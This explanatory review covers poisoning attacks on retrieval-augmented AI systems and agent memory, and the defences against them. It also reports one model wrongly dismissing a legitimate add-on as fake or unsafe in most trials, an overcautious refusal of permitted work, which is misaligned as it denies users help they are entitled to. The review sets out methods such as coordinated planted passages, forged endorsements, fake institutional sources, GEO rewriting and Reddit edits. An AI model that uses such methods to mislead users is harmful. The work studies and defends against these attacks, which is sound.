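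Both guarantees also count only passages that help to answer the question, which may be few. In the Google results that Shen and colleagues collected, only 19 to 31 percent of the passages for a question contained the right answer, depending on the collection, or about two or three in ten. An attacker may therefore need only three passages for a majority, rather than the six needed for a majority of all ten. To test several poisoned passages at once, Shen and colleagues replaced unhelpful passages with paraphrases of helpful ones. With four of ten passages poisoned, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52 percent of one set of questions correctly, compared with 26 percent for RobustRAG.

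Results are worse when the attacker competes with ordinary retrieval results. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three passages per NQ question, worded differently but supporting the same false claim. At least one reached the top five for 94.1 percent of questions, and all three did for 52.9 percent, which gave the attacker an outright majority. The two defences had the same results:

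| Poisoned passages among the five | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% |
| 2 | 51.9% |
| 3 | 59.1% |

Overall, the attack succeeded 51.2 percent of the time with either defence and 57.6 percent with none. The defences also reduced correct answers on clean data from 32.8 to 21.6 percent. Li and colleagues stress that this doesn't disprove the guarantees, which don't apply once the attacker has a majority. But the attack still succeeded half the time with only two of five passages planted, probably because fewer than three of the remaining passages contained the right answer. The test somewhat favoured the attacker, since the researchers inserted the planted passages directly into a list of 50 candidates.

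Other defences based on agreement fail at similar points. *RAGSentinel* (2026) reports attack success below 14 percent with one or two poisoned passages, but the attacker's answers overtook the correct ones once there were four or more. Mohanty and colleagues calculated that the later stages of their system would work until half of the retrieved passages were poisoned, but they measured a threshold of 21 percent on NQ, or about one passage in five. Their calculation counted passages and ignored how closely they agreed. Planted passages that all repeat one claim may well agree more closely than genuine ones written for different purposes.

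Li, Guo and Xu instead treated close agreement as a warning sign. Their system, CoordGuard, removes a group of retrieved passages that resemble both the question and one another. This cut the attack's success rate from 57.6 to 16.7 percent, but correct answers on clean data fell from 32.8 to 19.2 percent, because true passages about the same fact also resemble one another. With a version that intervened only in unusual cases, 31.5 percent of answers on clean data were correct and 33.1 percent of attacks succeeded. Neither CoordGuard nor a defence that rewards agreement can determine from the agreement alone whether the passages are independent.

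A trust score from outside the retrieved passages could loosen the assumption about how many passages are poisoned. Shen and colleagues, who cite TrustRank as a forerunner, describe a version of ReliabilityRAG that draws many small samples of passages, choosing each passage with a probability proportional to its weight, which could be a PageRank score. The result then depends on the poisoned passages' share of the total weight rather than their number, so fifty poisoned passages with almost no trust would do less harm than one with a great deal. If poisoned passages hold 10 percent of the weight, on average 81 percent of two-passage samples will be clean, and the chance that most of 20 such samples are clean is at least 97.9 percent.

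Shen and colleagues had only search rankings to use as weights in their experiments. They argue that high ranks are hard for an attacker to reach after two decades of work against web spam, whereas Xiang and colleagues regard both rank and date as too easy to manipulate. In the experiments, the poisoned passage survived the filter for 0.8 percent of questions when it ranked last of 50 and for 61.4 percent when it ranked first. A system that weights passages by trust in their source would give the same advantage to a false passage under a trusted name.

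## Provenance labels and the cost of excluding untrusted documents

An operator can also judge a document by the route it took into the corpus. This requires neither links nor agreement with other documents, and an attacker can't change the route by rewording a passage. But any system that acts on such a judgement will sometimes discard a document that has the right answer. The fourth premise of the argument for trust propagation is that this does little harm, because the answers people need are also in trusted documents.

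### What a channel label records

The most direct test of this premise comes from agent memory. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Many agents save notes to retrieve in later sessions. These notes form a small retrieval corpus that grows as the agent works and can include text from any web page it reads.

Aegis, an open-source memory system from the company Quantify Labs, labels every item by the channel it arrived through. The user's own messages count as internal, while web pages, tool output and notes from other agents count as untrusted. Karunanidhi (2026) stresses in *Utility Under Attack* that an item with either label may be accurate or wrong. The labels are easy to assign because software doesn't need to know whether anything in a document is true.

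*TRACE* (2026) illustrates the difference with a genuine booking confirmation. If the customer cancels, the confirmation's provenance doesn't change, but anyone who relies on it will wrongly believe the booking still stands.

An operator can use the label to refuse untrusted documents at entry, rank them lower, or cap how many untrusted passages the model receives.

### Refusal at entry

Refusing untrusted documents is the simplest policy and gives the strongest protection. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tests a provenance check on entries before they enter the memory of agents that run on a user's own device. Planted entries succeeded about 80 percent of the time without the check and never with it. The complete protection follows from the test's design, in which every planted entry had an origin that scored below the check's threshold.

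*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that no check at admission can stop coordinated poisoning at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Refusing a whole channel can stop the poisoning from that channel, but it has the worst possible false-alarm rate because it also rejects every genuine document there.

### A test with false memories

Karunanidhi measured the downsides of excluding untrusted content. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, and the experiments test the company's product, but the main results are unfavorable to the product, so the conflict of interest is less of a reason to distrust them.

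The test used LongMemEval, a public benchmark in which the answer to each question lies in about 50 past chat sessions. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in the question's wording. For instance, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, and the false exchanges put the number at 15. The 360 false exchanges made up 1.2 percent of the memory store. They contained no instructions, and nobody had optimized them against the retriever.

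Aegis screens the content of every item before saving it, but the screen refused none of the 360 items. It performed better on a standard collection, where it caught 83.2 percent of the hidden instructions with a language model as its last stage. That version also flagged 3.5 percent of harmless texts that contain suspicious words. The paper's abstract reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent alongside the 83.2 percent, but the lower rate comes from a version without the language model, which caught only 62 percent of the hidden instructions.

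Accuracy fell from 85 percent (102 correct answers) to 30 percent (36). For each question, the system gave the model 15 memories, including all three false ones, and a false memory always ranked first.

### The margin

Aegis has a second defence, which is to rank memories partly by their channel. Leaving out three smaller terms, it scores each memory as

score = w_s · s + w_t · τ

Here s is the memory's similarity to the question and τ is a fixed trust value, which is 0 for untrusted memories and 0.7 for internal ones. The weights w_s and w_t set the importance of each. An untrusted memory with similarity s_u ranks above an internal one with similarity s_i if

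w_s · s_u > w_s · s_i + w_t · 0.7

Writing Δ for the difference of 0.7 in trust, this becomes

s_u − s_i > w_t · Δ/w_s

The right-hand side is the margin, the lead in similarity that an untrusted memory needs. Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.7 × 0.15/0.60 = 0.175. The false memories copied the question's wording, so they were 0.32 closer to it than the genuine evidence was, which exceeded the margin. Karunanidhi then tried w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, which raises the margin to 0.544.

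Suppose the genuine memory has a similarity of 0.50 and the false one 0.82. With the shipped weights, the genuine memory scores 0.405 and the false one 0.492. With the new weights, they score 0.470 and 0.369, so the genuine memory ranks higher.

The measured results agree with the arithmetic.

| False memories | Trust weight w_t | Correct answers | False share of the 15 retrieved | False memory ranked first |
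|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 360 | 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 360 | 0.15 (shipped) | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| 360 | 0.35 | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped setting produced two more correct answers than no defence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The higher weight helped but recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. A false memory reaches the model if it outranks the fifteenth-best internal memory, even if it ranks below the genuine evidence, and on average more than one false memory per question still did so.

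### When the true answers are untrusted

In these tests, only the false memories had the untrusted label, so the label identified the attacker's text perfectly. Karunanidhi ran two more tests to remove this advantage.

One test labelled a random selection of harmless exchanges untrusted, so about 94 percent of untrusted memories were harmless. The higher weight still raised accuracy from 31.7 to 70.0 percent. However, none of the relabelled exchanges contained an answer, so the weight pushed out irrelevant text along with the false memories. This probably made the questions easier, so Karunanidhi treats 70 percent as an upper bound.

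The other test had no false memories, but the exchanges containing the true answers were labeled untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8 percent (103 correct answers) without the trust weight to 4.2 percent (5 correct answers) with the higher weight, and the answer did not reach the model for any question. Karunanidhi had predicted this from the formula before running the test. The model abstained in 96 percent of cases, which is better than giving a false answer, but the memory had become useless. An administrator who labels a good source too cautiously would cause the same failure without any attack.

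Like refusal, the higher weight therefore kept out every true answer from an untrusted channel, but it gave less protection because it let in some of the false memories, which resembled the questions more closely than the true answers did.

Real systems fall somewhere between the two tests. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so if 10 percent of questions depend on untrusted evidence, about 10 percent of the answers disappear. On questions that an attacker had targeted, the higher weight raised accuracy by 17.5 points in the original test and 38 points in the more favorable one. On questions that depended on untrusted evidence, it lowered accuracy by 82 points. Exclusion therefore increases the number of correct answers only if the attacker targets at least roughly two to five times as many questions as depend on untrusted evidence. An operator who considers a false answer much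 worse than no answer would accept a lower ratio.

Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on the corpus. An operator can check it by rerunning a sample of past questions without the untrusted documents and counting how many no longer get an answer.

### Whether any weight could work

Karunanidhi concludes that an additive trust weight has no usable setting for this kind of corpus, because any weight that resists the attacker also excludes untrusted content. However, the experiments tried only two settings, leaving a wide range of margins between them untested.

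With a margin of 0.35, genuine internal evidence would still outrank a false memory that was 0.32 closer to the question. A true answer from an untrusted channel would reach the model if it was more than 0.35 closer to the question than the fifteenth-best internal memory. Such a gap is unlikely in a long chat history, where many memories resemble any given question, so Karunanidhi is probably right about the case tested. The gap could be common in a broad corpus with only one or two documents on a subject. But an attacker who refined the wording could presumably bring a false memory more than 0.32 closer, and the margin would have to rise again.

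Other formulas face the same trade-off. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies similarity by a value for the type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text. (*MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a similar multiplication for agent memory, with trust based on each item's recorded history.) In the reranking test, which used ten health questions and 120 documents, the share of the top five that matched the question's topic rose from 48 to 72 percent. The share of planted misleading documents fell only from 32 to 28 percent and rose for two of the ten questions, even though every planted document was correctly labeled as a low-value source. These results give little reason to prefer multiplication, though the sample is small.

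This scheme gives unknown sources a value of 0.35, below the 0.40 for user-generated content. A document of unknown origin therefore needs 2.7 times the similarity of a peer-reviewed one to rank equally.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a stricter rule on a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. The reliability of each incoming statement is the lower of the trust placed in its channel and the confidence of its wording. Wording alone would be a poor guide, since false statements in an authoritative tone scored 0.96. Under the combined rule, 50 false statements from a channel with a trust of 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted statements.

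The update formula explains why repetition didn't help. If a fact has two possible values, a statement with r = 0.2 counts as four times as likely to be wrong as right, so every repetition of a lie strengthens the belief that it is false. The same happens to true statements from that channel. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent on average, and to 21 percent in the noisiest scenario. The channel's trust level was given in these simulations, but they show the same drawback as Karunanidhi's test in a quite different system.

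### Estimating the reliability of each source

One way to lower the cost is to stop treating everything from a channel alike. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate a separate reliability for each source by comparing it with the others. Their system, RA-RAG, first answers a set of check questions from each source's documents separately. It begins with equal weights and takes a vote on every question. A source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring cases where it has no answer. Its new voting weight is

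v = N · w − 1

where N is the number of sources. The system then repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, and a reliability of 0.1 gives −0.1.

Each source has one vote, however many documents it publishes, so an attacker gains nothing by flooding the corpus from a single site. An attacker who sets up many sites would still gain votes, and the first round is a plain majority vote.

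RA-RAG consults sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found four with relevant information. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, this took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to consult all of them, and accuracy was 76.8 percent instead of 78.0 percent.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimation step on real claims, using Google News to find other sources. The system's verdicts on individual claims were right 95 and 93 percent of the time for two politicians, but 79.5 percent of the time for an X account that shares breaking news, because fewer other sources had covered such recent events. The researchers expect similar trouble with specialized topics. Cross-checking therefore works best for well-covered subjects, where losing one source would matter least.

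### A cap on untrusted passages

Karunanidhi proposes a cap instead of a weight but has not built one. The system would rank untrusted passages among themselves and allow them only a fixed number of places in the model's prompt. An attacker's passages could not exceed that number, however closely they matched the question, and trusted passages would not displace all the genuine untrusted ones merely by scoring higher.

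Search engines have long used a different kind of cap, which limits the number of pages per site and ignores trust. Since June 2019, Google has generally shown no more than two pages from one site among its top results, as Newcomb reported in *Google Is Changing Its Search Results. Here’s What to Expect* (2019). It makes exceptions when more pages from one site seem especially relevant. Under this cap, several untrusted sites could still fill the first page together.

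Karunanidhi's figures give a rough idea of how a cap by trust level would perform. In the main test, the three false memories took 3 of the 15 places, so a cap of 20 percent would have removed none. A cap of one place would have removed two, but the remaining false memory would probably have taken that place ahead of any genuine untrusted document, since it was closer to the question. In the test with untrusted answers and no attack, about half of the retrieved memories contained evidence when the trust weight was off. A cap of three would have let three of these through, whereas the higher weight let through none. Three might be too few for a question whose answer combines several memories.

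A cap would probably work best together with a defence that compares passages. The guarantee that Shen and colleagues prove for ReliabilityRAG holds only if attackers control at most a fifth of the retrieved passages. If the trusted channels are clean, a cap of 3 untrusted passages in 15 meets that condition. The defence would still tend to discard a true report that contradicted all the older passages.

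Capping untrusted passages also doesn't guarantee them a place. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) proposed reserving places for unproven pages in search results. The method leaves the top few results alone and fills each later position, with a fixed probability, from a pool of these pages. In a trial of a simpler version, 962 volunteers rated jokes on a website for 45 days. For one group, new jokes appeared just below position 20 instead of at the bottom, and the share of votes that rated a joke funny was about 60 percent higher. But nobody stood to profit from planting bad jokes, whereas a spammer could create thousands of new pages to claim the reserved places.

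### Who bears the cost of exclusion

Excluding untrusted documents most hurts sources that have had no chance to earn trust. TrustRank gave a trust score of zero to sites without inlinks, and new sites usually start without any. Pandey and colleagues cite a model in which a good new page takes more than 60 times as long to gain recognition when pages are ranked by popularity as when people find pages only by browsing. Users rarely see the new page, so few of them link to it, and its rank stays low.

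The same circle appears in the health experiment by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon. They updated the trust values after each question, using perfect feedback about which documents were relevant. After ten questions, the value for government sources had risen from 0.90 to 0.995, but the value for unknown sources was still 0.35 because none had reached the top five and so none had received feedback.

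Trust screening puts first reports at a disadvantage because nothing yet confirms them. Google partly compensates by favoring fresh pages after events such as earthquakes, and by showing a notice when it has little confidence in the available results. A retrieval system could likewise return an unconfirmed report with a warning.

Small languages are at a disadvantage when trust follows links. *Mapping an Audience Centric World Wide Web* (2016) cites a Google study of 2008 data in which most sites linked almost entirely to sites in their own language and in English. Among links from Urdu pages, 43 percent led to English pages. TrustRank would therefore send roughly 43 percent of the trust that Urdu pages pass on to English pages, few of which would link back. A seed set chosen mostly from English sites would make this worse.

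The bias can start before any screening. Baack notes that Common Crawl's preference for frequently linked domains makes it less likely to include digitally marginalized communities. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, and has asked the public to suggest pages in other languages.

Niche experts often publish on sites that few others link to. *Hubs or Fringes* offers some evidence that such sites hold knowledge missing from the center of the web. A language model trained on an equal mix of text from central and peripheral hosts averaged 41.4 percent on 23 tests, compared with 39.8 percent for one trained on a random sample. Peripheral text helped most with factual knowledge and common sense. The gain is small, and it was measured for training rather than retrieval, where a single missing page can matter more.

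*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* suggests a less wasteful alternative to excluding obscure sites. It estimates that each crawl it examined left unfetched tens of millions of high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. In simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages from every host and then fetched more from the hosts with the best samples collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as one that treated all hosts equally. An operator could sample unknown sites in the same way before deciding whether to admit them. However, the study's classifiers score quality from the text alone, so a person would still have to check the facts in the sample.

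## Passages that imitate or borrow a trusted source

The third premise of the argument for trust propagation is that trust in a source carries over to each passage under its name. An attacker can exploit this with a passage that only imitates a trusted source, or with one that actually appears under the source's name. How much a provenance check helps depends on which method the attacker used.

| What the attacker has done | What the check finds | Whether it helps |
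|---|---|---|
| Copied a trusted source's style | The passage's real origin | Yes, if the score depends only on origin |
| Registered a look-alike domain | A domain nobody has approved | Yes, if software compares the exact name |
| Put a false passage on a trusted site | The trusted site | No, if one score covers the whole site |
| Got a trusted source to repeat a false claim | The trusted source | No |

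### Copied style

Anyone can copy a health agency's headings, tone and reference format, and a language model makes this almost effortless. But copying them does not raise a document's score if the score depends only on the document's recorded origin.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested the imitation of trusted sources on AI agents that keep notes between sessions. In one test, an attacker who knew how the defence worked planted notes containing forged endorsements such as "[Bank-confirmed]". These attacks succeeded 22.2 percent of the time with no defence and 12.9 percent when a language model screened the notes for malicious content. A rule that ignored the text and used only each note's recorded origin stopped them all.

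Style still matters when the language model writes the answer, because the model reads the text. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or rewriting pages so that AI search engines cite them more often, for instance by adding statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) present a defence against malicious GEO. They assume that the attacker leaves a page's facts unchanged, so neither fact-checking nor measuring perplexity helps much.

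The first stage of their system, GEO Defender, adjusts the reranker, the model that orders the retrieved pages. Each training example contains a question, an ordinary page, a GEO-rewritten copy of that page and another relevant page. If π₀(d) is the probability that the original reranker assigns to page d, and π(d) the probability after training, the change is

r(d) = log(π(d)/π₀(d))

Training raises r for both ordinary pages relative to the rewritten copy. It also penalizes the squared difference between the two ordinary pages' r values, so that they keep roughly their old order.

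The second stage gives the answering model a list of advice on how to use its sources. Another language model drafts this advice by comparing answers where the attack failed with answers where it succeeded or where the answering model ignored too much good evidence.

Across seven rewriting methods and five models, GEO Defender cut the average success rate of attacks from 50.32 to 6.20 percent while preserving 94.12 percent of the models' use of ordinary evidence. It did so with only 36 training examples, which suggests that automatic rewriting leaves a pattern a defender can learn. But the defence does not look for false statements, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that good pages also contain statistics and citations. An honest publisher who used the same rewriting methods would presumably lose rank too.

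### Look-alike domains

Suppose a health agency publishes at agency.example and an attacker registers agency-guidance.example. Software that compares the full name with a list of approved domains treats the new domain as unknown, and TrustRank gives it no initial trust. But a person adding sites to a seed list, or a language model that receives the address along with the text, may misidentify it as the agency's own domain.

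In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how readily search agents (language models that search the web before answering) endorse invented sources. They wrote 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request, they took ten real Google results and replaced or altered the first one, or the first three, to promote a particular brand. They tried six versions of the attack on 13 models. The table shows how often the agent recommended the brand.

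| Attack | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Brand promoted only in the search snippet | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One forged institutional source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent sources | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Forged institution, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

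Across all six attacks, the success rate was 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. When the forged institution and its two citing pages failed to make the agent recommend the brand, the agent's answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15 percent of cases.

A further test on Gemini 3 Flash compared repeating one forged source with showing several different ones. Showing the same source two or three times made almost no difference, but raising the number of different sources from one to three increased the success rate from 39 to 77 percent. The position of these sources among the ten results had no significant effect. The model treated the pages as independent sources, although one attacker had written them all.

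Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to question and cross-check its sources. It lowered the attacks' success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points on the three models they tested. Running the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, helped two of them, but on Gemini 3 Flash it raised the success rate of attacks using a single forged institution by 31.8 points.

The simulated attacker controlled no government, university or Wikipedia pages, so a list restricted to such sites would have excluded all the fabricated sites, but also many honest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a similar mistake in a side test about installing add-ons for OpenClaw, dismissing OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases with no attack under way. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, gave the installation command for a fabricated add-on in all 10 attacks.

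The success rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve on the live web, because the fabricated pages always appeared in the results. The models also date from May 2026 or earlier.

### False passages on trusted hosts

An attacker can place text on a trusted domain through comments, wiki edits, rented sections or hacked pages. If the whole site has a single trust score, that text receives it too.

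*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, June 2026) uses a Cornell Tech paper to explain why Google's ban on manipulating AI answers is difficult to enforce at the source. The paper is almost certainly *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), which 404 Media covered the same month in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Deep-research agents break a question into many web searches and write a long report from the results.

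An attacker can't predict exactly what an agent will search for, but agents often retrieve the same pages for different questions. Zhang and colleagues gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 percent of the URLs they retrieved were on platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users supply the content. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

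The researchers then simulated an edit to the most frequently retrieved user-written page on each topic. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to that page's snippet, recommending something made up, such as a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin. The page came up in 57 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the agent, and the finished report mentioned the invented name in 22 to 37 percent. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the researchers added a longer false passage to the end of up to three of them. This false text made up at most 4 percent of what the agents retrieved, and 18 to 31 percent of reports mentioned the name.

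The results also depended on the subject. Among runs that retrieved the altered snippet, 45 to 100 percent of reports mentioned a fake roadside assistance service, but only 0 to 30 percent mentioned a fake cryptocurrency investment.

These tests favor the attacker. The researchers chose each target page from records of what that agent had retrieved, while an outsider would have to estimate which pages it retrieves. They also used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write the reports. They didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. On the same questions, 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research led to user-written pages, compared with 0.4 percent for OpenAI's agent, so exposure varies widely between products.

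After an early draft of the paper appeared, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognized such attacks there and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10 percent of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

Blocking the eight largest user-written platforms stops this attack. It reduced the number of addresses per question from 12.5 to 10.2 and barely changed a language model's average grade for the reports, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the grade captures the loss, since it mostly reflects how well the reports are written. For instance, a forum may be the only place that explains how to cancel a particular subscription.

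Moderators can also miss fake articles for years. Zhang and colleagues cite the "Zhemao hoaxes", in which one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia. The articles went undiscovered for over a decade.

A more selective check would score each account, section or page revision instead of the whole host. On Wikipedia, for example, it could give less weight to a recent edit by a new account than to a paragraph that many editors have left in place. This weighting would not have caught the Zhemao articles, which were old by the time anyone questioned them.

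### Paid placements in China

On March 15, 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed how easily someone can place false content on platforms that AI systems read. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes the demonstration. At the broadcaster's request, an industry insider invented a wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". He used commercial GEO software to publish reviews by imaginary customers and experts. A popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and more than one was three days later. He published just over ten fake articles, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026).

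This staged demonstration used one product, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of its scale in *GEOHunter*. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for the names of the vendor's other apparent clients, which led them to 3,755 accounts on three Chinese content platforms. They analyzed 1,985 of these accounts and identified 466,357 probable paid articles, although an annotator who checked 153 articles agreed with only 89 percent of the labels.

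The accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts, but have a median of nine followers on the video platform Bilibili. The analysis excluded 51 genuine news outlets that also carried sponsored content of this kind. A check that relied on trust in established outlets would have admitted that content.

Tang and colleagues tested nine AI search services from China and the United States with questions that the articles targeted. Accounts in the network had written at least 4.5 percent of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share was 20 percent when they also counted copies on other sites and every page that mentioned the client, but this is an upper bound because some of those pages were genuine coverage. On eight of the services, 52 percent of answers named the client and 68 percent named the leading brand in the same category. Nobody knows how often the services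 would have named these clients without the articles.

The influence showed more directly when the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road bikes. In two of three runs, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in which the "king" was a client of the network. Of the 98 pages cited in those answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

The domain name would not have helped detect these articles, because millions of honest users publish on the same platforms. Account behavior was much more informative. Tang and colleagues flagged an account if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two others. In a test on 72 accounts, about 92 percent of those flagged belonged to the network, and the rule caught about 92 percent of the network's accounts. All 72 had already published an article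 with a client's name in the title, so the rule would raise more false alarms among accounts in general. Platform operators have the account data this rule needs, but people building a retrieval corpus often have only the page.

### False claims that a trusted source repeats

If a reputable newspaper prints a false claim from a press release, the claim receives the newspaper's trust score. Checking the newspaper's identity will not reveal the problem, because the article did come from the newspaper. Something similar can happen in an AI system when software summarizes an untrusted document and stores the summary as its own text.

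*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (November 2026) tested a defence for a retrieval system covering building regulations. The system, LightRAG, uses a language model to write descriptions of the things and relationships mentioned in each document. The defence excluded passages from any document whose digital fingerprint was not on an approved list. It blocked every poisoned passage, but some attacks still succeeded, all through the descriptions. In a separate test with a genuine but unregistered amendment, the amendment's wording reached the prompt through the descriptions for 14 of 16 test items, although the filter had blocked its passages.

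Louck calls this laundering and describes three ways to do it. An agent can rewrite untrusted text in its own words. A trusted tool can return content that the attacker supplied, which resembles the newspaper case. Or the attacker can plant several items that appear to confirm one another. In each case the text looks more trustworthy, although no trusted party has approved it.

The argument is about defences that decide whether an agent may act on a stored note. Let D(x) be the level of authority that a defence gives to note x. The defence is "malleable" if the attacker has some sequence τ of these transformations for which

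D(τ(x)) > D(x)

Louck uses a program to check every reachable state of a small model and proves three results about it. A defence based on a note's content, or on a derivation record that rewriting can erase, is malleable and lets an untrusted note cause a harmful action. An untrusted note can also cause a harmful action if the system doesn't fix each note's origin when writing it. When the system fixes the origin and raises a note's authority only under strict conditions, no untrusted note can cause a harmful action in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

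The proposed system therefore labels each item, when it is written, with the channel it came through, and later rewriting cannot raise that label. A summary inherits the lowest trust level among its source texts, and a tool's output inherits the lowest among its inputs. An agent can act on untrusted information only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that specific action.

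These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The software assigns every label correctly, from a channel whose identity it has verified.
- The attacker cannot forge labels, break the cryptography or control the user's approvals.
- The attacker does not control two independent trusted sources.
- The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. Louck argues by hand that the safety result extends to larger systems, but the program has not checked that argument in full.

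Karunanidhi, whose tests used similar channel labels, simply assumed that attackers could not raise the trust level of what they wrote.

The table shows how often attacks led to a harmful action, averaged over eight language models.

| What the defence relies on | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Content of the note | 0% | 68% |
| Record of derivation | 0% | 47% |
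| Origin fixed at writing | 0% | 0% |

Louck wrote the simple rules that stand in for the rival defences, so these figures add little to the theorem. A separate test with a real language model as judge is more convincing. The model scored each note for malice, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked it. At the strictest setting that still allowed every legitimate action, 25.9 percent of the laundered attacks succeeded, and only blocking every action reduced this to zero.

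The result about derivation records covers only records that an attacker can erase or that treat a trusted tool's output as trusted regardless of its inputs. Louck accepts that a tamper-proof record that also included the origin would work, but counts it as a version of the proposed system.

For a system that answers questions, Louck's main limitation is that it protects actions but not answers. Untrusted notes can still bias what the model tells the user, and in the experiments they often did so under every defence, including this one. The system can, however, use the label to warn the user that a claim came from an untrusted page.

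Labels also help only after text enters the system. A newspaper article doesn't list everything its author read, so the operator can't trace a false claim back to the press release. Requiring a second trusted source helps only if that source did its own checking. In one of Louck's tests, the attacker controlled two trusted sources that shared an upstream provider. Simply counting confirmations let 67 percent of attacks succeed, while counting the two as one source stopped them all. By the same logic, two newspapers that reprint one agency report should count as one source.

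### What a signature proves about a text

Signed origin records can make the label harder to forge. The best-known standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), uses records that contain details such as who or what created a file and how it was later edited. The signer signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can then check which key was used and whether the record has changed since. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust decisions are based on the signer's identity.

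C2PA (2025) states that its signed credentials show only whether provenance information is well formed and free from tampering, not whether it is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) adds that someone can strip the provenance record from a file and attach an altered one. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the check for changes to a file ignores those in an "exclusion range", a set of positions in the file that the signature does not cover.

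The standard also covers text, though most discussion of it concerns photographs and video. Software can put the record in a comment or header of a structured text file, as Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_structured_text* documents, or store it separately if the format has no place for it.

Suppose a health agency digitally signs all its guidance. Someone who copies its style cannot produce its signature. The owner of a look-alike domain can sign pages under their own name, so software must compare the signer with an approved list. An intruder who alters a page on the agency's site will break the signature if the agency keeps its key elsewhere, but not if the site automatically signs whatever it publishes. A paid article the agency chose to sign would pass the check, and so would a false claim it repeated in good faith.

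A signature on old guidance also remains valid after the guidance changes, so a corpus needs a record of which version is current. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) shows a similar problem with origin labels in agents, where an attacker can still replay, reorder or omit a user's genuine instructions if the system checks only where they came from.

Retrieval adds a practical difficulty because the signature covers the whole file, but the system splits the file into passages. The operator has to check the signature before splitting and attach the result to every passage, which fixes each passage's origin when it is written to the corpus. If another site quotes a paragraph of the guidance, even exactly, the quotation lacks the signature, so a missing signature is weak evidence against a text.
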